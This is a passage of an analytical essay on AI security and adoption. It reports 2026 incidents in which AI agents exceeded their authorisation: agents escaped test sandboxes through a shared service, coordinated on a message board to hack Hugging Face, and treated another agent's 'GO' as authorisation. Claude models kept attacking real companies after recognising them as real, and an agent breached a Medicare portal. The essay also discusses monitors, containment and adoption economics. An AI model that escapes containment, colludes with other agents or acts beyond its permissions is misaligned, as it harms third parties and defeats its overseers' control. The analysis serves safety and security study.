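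There is less public evidence of actual theft. RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model by 2024 and arguably a second, citing reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. The best-known accusations of 2025 and 2026 concern distillation rather than stolen files. The scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that weights have not been stolen, because a careful thief leaves the original files in place and a developer that discovers a theft has reasons not to disclose it.

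Reaching SL5 would also change what a developer can sell. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special buildings for running models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and software simple enough for engineers to prove parts of it correct. The operator has to work with limited outside connections and fixed software. A defence ministry might accept these limits for a few important systems, but they would be much harder for a company that serves millions of customers over the internet and updates its models every few weeks.

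## Misuse and unauthorised action by AI systems

AI security in the technical sense protects AI systems against outside attackers. It does not deal well with cases where the AI system is itself the source of the danger. A customer may use a model to break into a hospital's computer systems, even if the developer has kept the model's weights secure. An AI agent may also break into those systems on its own, during a task that nobody meant to involve real targets.

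### Misuse of a working model

NIST's taxonomy lists misuse as a separate attacker's goal because it need not damage the AI system. If a criminal uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's software, the harm falls on the hospital, which may never have bought any AI. The developer can call this a security failure if the criminal had to get past the model's refusals, but if he used an open model that never refuses, he attacked only the hospital.

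Developers' own tests give some idea of how much a model could help a criminal. One test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, models had solved all but 198 of the 898 tasks at least once. A criminal couldn't rely on getting the same results, because a task counts as solved even if the models failed at it many times first.

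Stronger evidence comes from a real attack that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found unreported flaws and combined them with passwords and keys left exposed on the internet. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters. OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

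The agents had advantages that an ordinary criminal lacks. They ran without the filters on OpenAI's commercial products, some could reason for far longer than customers' agents can, and hundreds of them shared their discoveries. But an attacker may not need these advantages. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three other organisations, in which Claude models mostly exploited weak passwords and similar basic mistakes.

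A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks has become a reason to restrict its release. The better a model is at finding flaws, the more damage a hostile customer can do on the first day. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, but customers will still know about the flaws they have found, and the developer can't recall open weights. Delaying release gives defenders time to use the model first. In the week of a June 2026 executive order on AI, Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's technology chief, described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as "cyber weapons". Military Times reported that he suggested developers voluntarily let the government examine such models for 30 days, which could reveal weaknesses in electricity grids and public hospitals. Michael said the companies had agreed to this. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering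 a major hack*, the administration had already sought to restrict who could use such models, on national security grounds.

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. Hugging Face said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the July attack. Restriction may also delay misuse only briefly, since OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon. The benefit of a delay therefore depends largely on the repairs that hospitals and grid operators make in the meantime.

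### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a routine run of ExploitGym. OpenAI was using it to measure how well several models could hack, so that it could choose suitable safeguards before release. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden the models' real ability. Each of the tens of thousands of agents was supposed to be alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the unauthorised activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

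OpenAI gave the agents access to a shared service that supplied the software they needed to install. Some agents found that they could use the service to leave messages for one another and exploit its flaws to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one of the three investigators came from another research group, Redwood Research.

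Impossible tasks caused much of this behaviour. For some ExploitGym tasks, the known flaw can't be exploited, but the agents rarely gave up. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also used two outsiders' accounts at other companies as bases for the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, though agents later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

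OpenAI and METR explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR thinks they were mainly after information about how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had already worked out the right flag but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

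METR took no payment for the inquiry, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the matter.

OpenAI handled its agents' unauthorised activity poorly. An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

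OpenAI then shut down the research model and its derivatives, locked away the weights, and removed the software service from the test environment. It cut back internet access and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of every tool-using agent at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and testing. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

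According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But its engineers improved the monitors after studying this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different one.

### Claude's break-ins from a misconfigured test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out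 of the test environment.

| Model | What it did | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Exposed credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Ran hidden code on 15 systems and took a security company's credentials | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
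| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the intended one | Compromised one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Four days later it began notifying the victims, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on the companies that run its tests. It also planned more training to correct how far Mythos 5 went.

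Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. This is fair for the research model, which stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after it had identified a real system in its reasoning, although in two it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise.

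Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that starts tens of thousands of agents for a single test should expect to see failures this rare.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine, a task unrelated to hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from e-mails and texts that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then tried the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password.

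The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. The known damage is therefore small, but the company responsible did the review.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It notified the Australian agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there saw the e-mail almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI about the delay and, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), also wanted to know why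 the government's own systems had missed the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story.

The tabled documents describe OpenAI's offer to brief the Australians but no new control specific to this breach. The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack would cover a similar agent in training or testing if the agent were capable enough to fall under the rule.

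None of the agents at Hugging Face, in Anthropic's tests or at Medicare had the full safeguards of a commercial product. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. A ministry that buys an assistant is therefore buying the safer configuration, although the evidence for this comes from the companies that sell these assistants. The Medicare case is still a concern, because looking up public spending is the kind of work that a ministry would give to an agent.

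### How far an agent resembles an insider

Organisations already face insider threats from people who misuse legitimate access, such as an employee who copies secret files. An AI agent resembles an insider because it needs credentials to do its work. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents set up their first message board with credentials that OpenAI had issued to them, without needing to exploit any flaw.

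Access control alone can't stop an AI system from misusing its permissions. Suppose a ministry's AI assistant may open 50,000 files and write to 200 addresses. It can then send any of those files to any of those addresses, which makes 10 million possible combinations. If it sends a confidential report to a contractor because this seems the quickest way to finish a task, the archive will let it read the report and the mail server will accept the message. Neither system checks whether that contractor should have the report.

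Several defences against human insiders also help with agents. The ministry can give the assistant only the files it needs for the current task, require an official to approve unusual messages, and watch for odd behaviour. It can also split sensitive work, so that an agent that reads secret files can't send mail. Splitting the work is effective only if the ministry also controls how the agents communicate. The ExploitGym agents were meant to be separate too, but they shared credentials and discoveries once they could leave messages.

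The agents differed from human insiders in motive. A human insider usually acts for money, out of anger or conviction, or under pressure, so a security officer looks for debts and grievances. The agents showed no such motives. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic saw no sign in its cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The warning signs were in the assignment. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board if they had a harder task or had reasoned about it for longer. A security officer would learn more by looking for impossible tasks and missing tools than by looking for a motive.

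METR says that after an AI system takes unauthorised action, investigators should look for its "motives", a word METR itself puts in quotation marks. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to find out how training and working conditions produced the behaviour.

Loyalty is also harder to rely on in AI models than in employees. An employer can vet a person and rely to some extent on years of good conduct. A model's closest equivalent to that record is its training, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the wrong conduct. Agents that got around obstacles by probing the systems they ran on were rewarded for finishing the task, and such probing became more common as training went on. The agents also did not reliably distinguish their operators from anyone else. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO"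 with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

Copies of the same model also behaved differently from one another. Some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and declined to take part. So if a ministry tests one copy and it behaves well, that is limited evidence of how a thousand other copies will behave.

The threat of punishment does almost nothing to deter AI agents. Dismissal or prison may deter an employee from selling a file, but an agent has no job or freedom to lose. A developer can retrain an agent, but this changes its future behaviour rather than giving it a reason to obey now. The threat of punishment can still influence the people who decide how to test and deploy agents.

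Comparing AI agents to employees can make the agents seem harder to manage than they are. A developer can, at least roughly, read an agent's reasoning, rerun its work with one detail changed and suspend all its copies at once, none of which an employer can do with an employee. This requires the developer to keep complete records and someone to examine them in time.

### Whether to call it security or safety

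Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) treats misaligned behaviour as a security matter. Apollo tests models for such behaviour, so it would benefit if defence agencies agreed. The paper is a preliminary reading of the House-passed version of the annual US defence bill for 2026, which required the Department of Defense to protect AI against threats including tampering, data poisoning and insiders. Apollo argues that a malicious outsider or insider could poison a model's training data, or deliberately design the model badly, so that its goals depart from what commanders intend. In a defence or intelligence agency, the resulting failure could threaten national security. Apollo also points to a proposed committee that would study how humans could override far more advanced systems.

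This argument offers limited support. The insiders it refers to are people who corrupt a model, which is data poisoning or sabotage and already part of AI security. Nobody is known to have corrupted the models that broke into Hugging Face or Medicare. The argument's only other basis is the size of the possible harm, which would also make a badly designed aircraft engine a security problem.

A better reason for the name is that a capable agent looks for another route when it is blocked, unlike the fog that defeats the drone's detector. After OpenAI blocked one of its agents' routes in early July, the agents found others within days. Engineers who contain such an agent must therefore plan for the worst case, as they would with a human attacker. The remedies are also familiar to security engineers. OpenAI's list starts with minimal permissions, isolation and strong authentication, and OpenAI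 adds that no single control is enough.

These break-ins can be called a safety problem because nobody intended them, and Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. The training process rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and a stronger sandbox would not have changed that. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An organisation that treats the problem as one of security may repair the sandbox and leave the model unchanged.

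Containing an agent therefore seems to be security work, while removing its reasons to break out is safety work, and an organisation needs both, whatever it calls them. OpenAI's experience also supports Qi and colleagues' warning about managing the two separately. In May, one team saw agents exchanging messages, which was evidence of a behavioural problem. In July, leaders treated the compromised software service as a security incident without understanding what those messages meant, and allowed the tests to resume. OpenAI now plans a single procedure that names which safety, security and alignment staff must respond and who may stop a run.

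## The argument that insecurity holds back adoption

An organisation that knows about these weaknesses can refuse to buy a learned system, restrict what the system does, or use it anyway. According to the adoption argument, many organisations take one of the first two options, and better security would change their minds. Writers on AI policy have made versions of this argument since at least 2019. Some claim that organisations are holding back, and others claim that organisations should hold back.

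### Three versions, 2019 to 2025

In his 2019 Belfer Center paper, Marcus Comiter mainly argued that organisations should be more hesitant to adopt AI. He thought that companies, police forces and armies were adopting machine learning systems with too little thought for attacks. He wanted each of them to run an "AI suitability test" with five questions: what value the system adds, how easily an adversary could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what the organisation would lose by going without the system, and whether there is an alternative that doesn't use AI. An organisation might then adopt the system, reject it, or use it only under human supervision. Comiter also wanted organisations to test the systems they already had, and in some cases to take the most vulnerable ones offline until they had updated them.

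He also gave the example of the American nuclear control system, part of which still ran on 1970s technology because the military considered the security flaws of newer computers too dangerous there. The system didn't use machine learning, but the case shows that an armed force will sometimes forgo a better technology because it is insecure.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, published its final report in 2021. Its 15 members came from technology companies, national security, business and universities. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* predicts that if AI systems routinely fail or are dangerously unpredictable, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress will not fund them. This prediction covers unreliability from any cause, not only attacks.

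The commissioners complained in NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* that engineers had, with rare exceptions, treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought. They nevertheless urged the government to adopt AI quickly. FedScoop, a trade publication, summarised their message to the Department of Defense as a choice between fielding AI fast and risking defeat in the next big war. Better security and rapid adoption are easily compatible only if security work speeds adoption up, or at least doesn't slow it much.

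*Securing Intelligence* (2025), an article from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the claim about behaviour most directly. It says that weak models, hasty deployment and better-equipped attackers "threaten to stall AI adoption". Banks face rules on the origin and explainability of their models, and stricter privacy standards have made health-care organisations more cautious, so advanced AI stays in peripheral jobs. The article also predicts that companies will keep agents in sandboxes until they can tell a hijacked agent from one working normally.

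The article's long discussion of deepfakes and AI-written phishing isn't relevant to the claim, because neither is an attack on a company's own AI. If organisations are deploying AI faster than they can secure it, insecurity hasn't held them back much. Insecurity could still be holding back adoption if employees use AI tools without approval while their company's official projects never get beyond a trial. But it would then affect which uses management approves more than how much people use AI.

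### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Learned systems have weaknesses that nobody can reliably remove.
2. Critical applications attract capable attackers.
3. The people responsible for critical applications will not accept the resulting risk, or should not.
4. Better security would therefore widen adoption.

The third premise can be read as a description of behaviour ("will not") or as advice ("should not"). Comiter's complaint about hasty adoption supports the advice but casts doubt on the description.

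Similar complaints are common. Andrew Lohn of CSET has said that policymakers pay too little attention to the risk of hacking while others push for adoption. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, says too many adopters of machine learning are "oblivious" to its vulnerabilities, and an organisation can't hold back because of a weakness it doesn't know about. According to The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI*, people in American national security already use AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and mission planning, and the open question is whether they can trust it.

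### Living with a model that attackers can fool

There is good evidence that nobody can reliably remove the weaknesses of learned systems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that beat seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Many of those defences blocked the usual attack calculations without making the model much harder to fool. Nasr and colleagues had similar success in 2025 against defences for language models.

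But an organisation deploys a whole system, and its engineers can assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm its errors cause. The NSCAI recommended designs that check the data going into a model, check the results it passes on, and raise an alarm when a component behaves oddly. CaMeL applies the same idea to agents. If such measures keep the damage small, a weakness in the model that can't be fixed is not a strong reason to avoid using it.

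How well this works depends on where the harm happens. Other software can stop the ministry's mail assistant from leaking a file, because the leak requires an action after the model's output. But when the drone's detector wrongly reports an empty road, the output itself is the harm, and correcting it requires a second source of information, such as another sensor or an analyst who looks at the pictures. If that second source is good enough to catch every mistake, the detector may not be adding much.

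Comiter used content filters on social networks to show that a vulnerable system can still be worth having. At worst, an attack makes the filter useless, which leaves the network no worse off than if it had never had one. No other method can check so many posts. After the 2019 shooting in New Zealand, Facebook's software removed 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads of the video, and the company used other methods for the rest. However, his reasoning holds only if the network keeps those other methods. A network that dismisses its human moderators because the filter seems to work, or an army that stops training photo analysts for the same reason, is worse off after a successful attack than it was before it adopted AI.

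Hospitals and banks rely on ordinary software even though nobody can remove all its flaws. Those flaws are easier to patch than a learned system's, but whether to use a learned system also depends on who would attack it and how much harm a successful attack would do.

### Whether attackers bother with the model

Much research on evasion assumes that the attacker computes gradients. In the 2023 conference paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that real attackers prefer simpler methods. They worked with people from industry and could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

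*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites this finding and gives reasons for it for software that looks for signs of hacking in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the detector's weights, and its owner doesn't let them query it. The measurements the detector uses also depend on each other, so an attacker who sends extra data to change one will usually change several more.

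This objection applies to one method of attack and doesn't show that attackers avoid learned systems. The 2026 paper describes the most practical attacks as trivially easy changes that require no knowledge of the model. If so, attacking these detectors takes less skill than the mathematical literature suggests, which shouldn't reassure a buyer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can also search without gradients, by making random changes to a malicious file and keeping the version that works best. Prompt injection can be even simpler, since the attacker may only need to write a convincing paragraph.

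Comiter expected people to call attacks on AI impractical, and he replied with the history of deepfakes. The technique was sophisticated, but once somebody put it into an app, amateurs could make fake videos on an ordinary gaming computer. He thought attacks on learned systems would become easier in the same way. The comparison fits jailbreaks well, because people can copy and paste them, but it fits the vehicle crew less well, because they still need a detector similar to the drone's to practise on.

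The incidents since 2025 mostly support Apruzzese and colleagues. In August 2025, the breach of Salesloft's Drift product exposed security tokens and compromised the data of more than 700 companies. Stolen tokens are an ordinary cybersecurity problem, although the Council on Foreign Relations article treats the breach as a warning about AI agents. That November, as Nguyen recalls in *Scaling Intelligence*, Anthropic disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude rather than attacked it. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through software flaws and passwords that had been exposed. Prompt injection against OpenAI's Atlas browser worked as soon as the browser was released, but the article's evidence comes from security researchers, not criminals. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are true, the distillation is the clearest case of well-funded outsiders targeting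 a model itself, though they wanted to copy it rather than make it malfunction.

This record is weaker evidence about critical applications than it seems. Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that attacks on deep-learning systems had mostly taken place in research settings, with some evidence of real ones. The experts at their workshop expected attacks wherever a criminal could make money or a state could gain a strategic advantage. Until organisations give machine-learning systems control over something valuable, neither has much reason to attack them. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that foreign adversaries will have more incentive to steal and sabotage American AI as it becomes more important to national security. Comiter adds that an enemy who has found a way to fool a military system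 may save it for a critical moment, since using it could reveal it. One would therefore expect few known attacks whether capable attackers are uninterested or waiting.

The preference for simpler means does affect how a buyer should count the risk. Suppose a spy has a 3% chance each year of stealing the ministry's archive through ordinary phishing. The mail assistant gives him a second, independent way in, with a 2% chance. If he tries both, his chance of success is

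$$1-(0.97\times 0.98)\approx 4.9\%$$

and the assistant has added almost two percentage points. If he only has time for one method, he chooses phishing, his chance stays at 3%, and the assistant has added nothing. A ministry with good passwords and well-trained staff may therefore add more risk by installing an assistant than a careless one would, because the assistant may become the easiest way in.

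### A break-even example

Suppose an electricity company is considering a learned system that would control part of its network. The system would save $B$ = 10 million dollars a year. A successful attack would cause a blackout and cost $L$ = 500 million. If $p$ is the extra chance of a successful attack each year because of the system, the average yearly gain is

$$B-pL$$

This is zero when $p = B/L = 10/500$, or 2%. The company gains an average of 5 million dollars a year at 1% and loses 5 million at 3%.

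Breaking even on average can still be unattractive. If the chance of a successful attack is 2% each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 18%. A company that would go bankrupt after a $500 million loss should insist on an annual chance much lower than 2%.

#### If nobody knows the chance

The company can't look up $p$ anywhere. Suppose its advisers think it 80% likely that the defences are good and the yearly chance is 0.1%, and 20% likely that the defences have a serious hole and the chance is 10%. The average is

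$$0.8\times 0.1\%+0.2\times 10\% = 2.08\%$$

This is slightly above the break-even point, so the company should decline, even though the system is probably safe. An enthusiast and a cautious engineer can agree on every fact and still disagree about the decision, because the enthusiast looks only at the likelier case, an average gain of 9.5 million dollars a year, while the engineer looks only at the worse one, an average loss of 40 million.

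No real test can establish for certain which case is true, but if one could, the company would install the system only in the safe case, and its average gain would be 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6 million dollars a year instead of nothing.

Experience is even less helpful. If the true chance of a successful attack were 25% a year, the company would still have about a 6% chance of going ten years without one. A manager could easily mistake such a run for proof that the system was secure. The chance may also rise during those years as attackers learn.

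#### If people check the system's decisions

The company could have engineers approve every important command before it takes effect. If this costs 4 million dollars a year, the yearly benefit falls to 6 million. If the engineers stop a share $r$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the new break-even point is

$$p=\frac{6}{500\,(1-r)}$$

| Share of attacks the engineers stop | Break-even chance of attack per year |
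|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 12% |

If the engineers stop 90% of attacks, the company could install a system with five times the risk that the advisers estimated and still be better off than before. But they have to stop 40% of attacks to get back to the 2% the company started with. If they approve everything out of habit, the company is worse off than it would be without them.

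It is hard to predict where real reviewers would fall in this table. The NSCAI warned that people trust machines too much in some circumstances and too little in others. An engineer who has approved thousands of sensible commands may not look closely at the next one, and a clever attacker will make the harmful command look routine. An engineer who distrusts the system will reject good commands, which reduces the benefit. Review also takes time, so it is better suited to a system that plans tomorrow's power supply than to one that has to react within a second.

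#### If somebody else pays

A blackout mostly hurts people who don't own the electricity company. Suppose the company would pay only 50 million of the 500 million dollars a blackout costs, and its customers would bear the rest. The break-even chance of a blackout is then 10/50, or 20%, for the company, but still 2% for the company and its customers together. At a 5% chance, the company gains 7.5 million dollars a year on average and its customers lose 22.5 million, so the company will want to install the system even though it shouldn't.

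The error can also go the other way. An official who would take the blame for an attack but get little credit for the savings might count only a tenth of the benefit. Her break-even point would then be a 1/500, or 0.2%, chance of attack. She would reject a system with a 1% chance, even though it would bring the public an average of 5 million dollars a year. In this case, insecurity would hold adoption back more than it should.

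Comiter worries about "monocultures", in which many organisations depend on the same model. These create a potential loss that individual buyers have no reason to count. Suppose 50 electricity companies each face a 2% chance of attack each year, and each successful attack causes a blackout costing 500 million dollars. If their systems are independent, the country can expect about one blackout a year. If they all use the same model and one attack works on every copy, the country faces a 2% chance each year of 50 blackouts at once, costing 25 billion dollars. The average annual cost is the same, but recovery is harder when all the networks fail together because none can help repair the others.

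### The cost of waiting

Anyone who waits for better security goes without AI's benefits in the meantime. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* warns that the American military will be at a disadvantage on the battlefield if it fails to adopt AI. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* quotes Henry Kissinger's observation that statesmen have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. On this view, an army that waits for proof that AI is secure may not get it until after a war in which it needed AI.

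In the electricity example, if a year's delay would also give a rival an advantage worth 20 million dollars, the yearly benefit of acting now rises to 30 million and the break-even point to 6%. But the 20 million is a guess, and people who favour adoption have an incentive to guess high.

The case for waiting also depends on whether the company can improve the system later. Suppose the system would run for ten years, the present version has a 1.5% chance of attack each year, and a version with a 1% chance will arrive next year. The present version brings an average of $2.5 million a year and the better one $5 million.

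| Choice | Average gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Install now, with no later upgrade | 25 million dollars |
| Wait a year for the better version | 45 million dollars |
| Install now and upgrade after a year | 47.5 million dollars |

Waiting is a mistake here if the system can be upgraded after deployment, but much better than deploying now if it can't, even though the present version is already past the break-even point. A mail assistant is fairly easy to upgrade because its developer can change the model overnight, while it is hard to upgrade a weapon that stays in service for decades with its detector built into the hardware.

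The point about rivals holds only if a hastily adopted system works against them. Comiter expected China to use autonomous systems to respond faster than people could. He proposed that the United States develop attacks on AI, as a modern form of radar jamming, to turn this strength into a weakness. China could do the same to an American system. If an army is first to field a detector but the detector is vulnerable, its enemy may know how to disable it, and its soldiers may by then be out of practice at working without it.

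The Council on Foreign Relations article responds differently to the fear of losing ground to China. It argues that security requirements may slow premature deployment but speed up responsible adoption, because organisations will use AI more widely if they trust it. This is plausible, but the article gives no case in which stricter requirements led to faster adoption. The argument also concerns the long run, so it doesn't address the concerns of a commander who expects to fight next year.

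### Adoption by lowering the standard

Insecurity may not stop military leaders from adopting AI systems, because they can accept more risk than they used to. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is happening. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry.

The argument starts from how engineers traditionally judge whether a dangerous system is safe enough. Someone decides how much risk is acceptable, and the engineers then have to show that the system stays below that limit. One common scale has four levels. A safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of those times. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths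 a year per million people, which he compared with the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

Khlaaf and West say that no democratic body has set such limits for AI, and that developers and some AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead. The developers justify these by pointing to a race with China. They have also changed what some technical terms mean. In safety engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI developers have used the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a general model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure. A high score on general puzzles is also little evidence of whether a model can pick out targets.

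As evidence, Khlaaf and West cite the Israeli army's use of general AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models were known to be weak in Arabic. Mistakes at that stage could carry over into other systems that recommended targets. In the United States, the Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models. Its work ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experiments, and little is public about that unit's testing methods. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

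These cases count against the claim that military operators will not accept insecure systems, since at least some will when they want the system badly enough. But a few cases can't show how many other projects an army rejected or delayed. Khlaaf and West themselves say that nobody had agreed on limits for AI, so the cases also don't show officials weakening an existing limit. Khlaaf and West are comparing AI with the standards for other dangerous systems, and much of their evidence concerns mistakes that no attacker caused.

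A defender of rapid adoption could ask what the army would have done without the translation software. If it had too few interpreters, it may have had to leave most messages unread or rely on rushed human work. Comiter's test includes this question about alternatives. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They seem right to worry about that when there is an attacker, because a phrase that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy, whereas interpreters make different mistakes from one another. When nobody is trying to cause mistakes, it is harder to dismiss a comparison with the people who would otherwise do the work.

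Their point about who should decide also applies to the break-even example. A blackout kills people, so the figure of 500 million dollars is not just an engineering estimate. It also depends on somebody's judgement of what those deaths were worth. If the supplier of the system chooses the figure, it in effect decides the result of the break-even calculation.

### Whether better security would widen adoption

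Better security leads to wider adoption only if poor security was holding adoption back. Google's *AI and the Future of National Security* attributes the problem to the government's outdated processes and recommends that officials streamline them. Google sells AI to governments, so it has an incentive to blame their processes rather than its product. Still, a project can fail regardless of the model's security because the model makes too many mistakes, costs too much or its use would break a law.

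Suppose that out of 100 proposed projects, 30 are too insecure, 40 are too unreliable and 20 have legal or purchasing problems, and that these faults occur independently. Then about 34 of the projects (100 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) can go ahead. Solving the security problem completely would raise that number to 48, so it would allow only about 14 of the 30 insecure projects to go ahead. If most of the insecure projects were also unreliable, it would allow even fewer.

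The best reply in defence of the argument is that the obstacles may overlap. Officials may take a long time to approve a system because they need evidence that it is secure. The privacy rules that slow down hospitals exist partly because thieves steal medical records. Work on security could therefore also shorten legal delays. A model that resists deliberate tricks may also cope better with unusual inputs that arise by accident. However, making a model harder to hack does not help a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan.

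Security measures also have costs. If the electricity company faces a 3% chance of attack, the system loses the company an average of $5 million a year. A measure that halves the chance saves $7.5 million a year, so it makes the system worth installing only if the measure costs less than $2.5 million a year. That cost includes any losses from reduced accuracy, slower decisions and tasks that the system can no longer do.

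Finally, buyers have to be able to recognise better security. The company in the example declined because its advisers were only 80% sure that the defences were good. If credible testing raised their confidence to 85%, the average chance of attack would fall from 2.08% to about 1.6%, and the company would install the system, even though nobody had changed its code. A supplier who improved the defences but couldn't prove it would not make the sale.

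## What adoption figures show

If poor security holds back AI adoption, organisations that know about the problem can be expected to either use little AI or keep it away from important work. Most published figures measure only the breadth of adoption, which is the number of people or organisations using AI. Depth of adoption covers which data each system can read, which actions it can take without approval, and how much harm a failure would cause.

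Security may well limit the depth of adoption without limiting its breadth. A ministry could give every official a chatbot that drafts memos from public documents, because an attacker who fooled it would gain little, and still refuse to let any AI agent make payments. A count of users would then show almost complete adoption. In the electricity company's calculation, deeper adoption increases the loss $L$ and so lowers the break-even chance of attack.

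### Counting users at the Department of Defense

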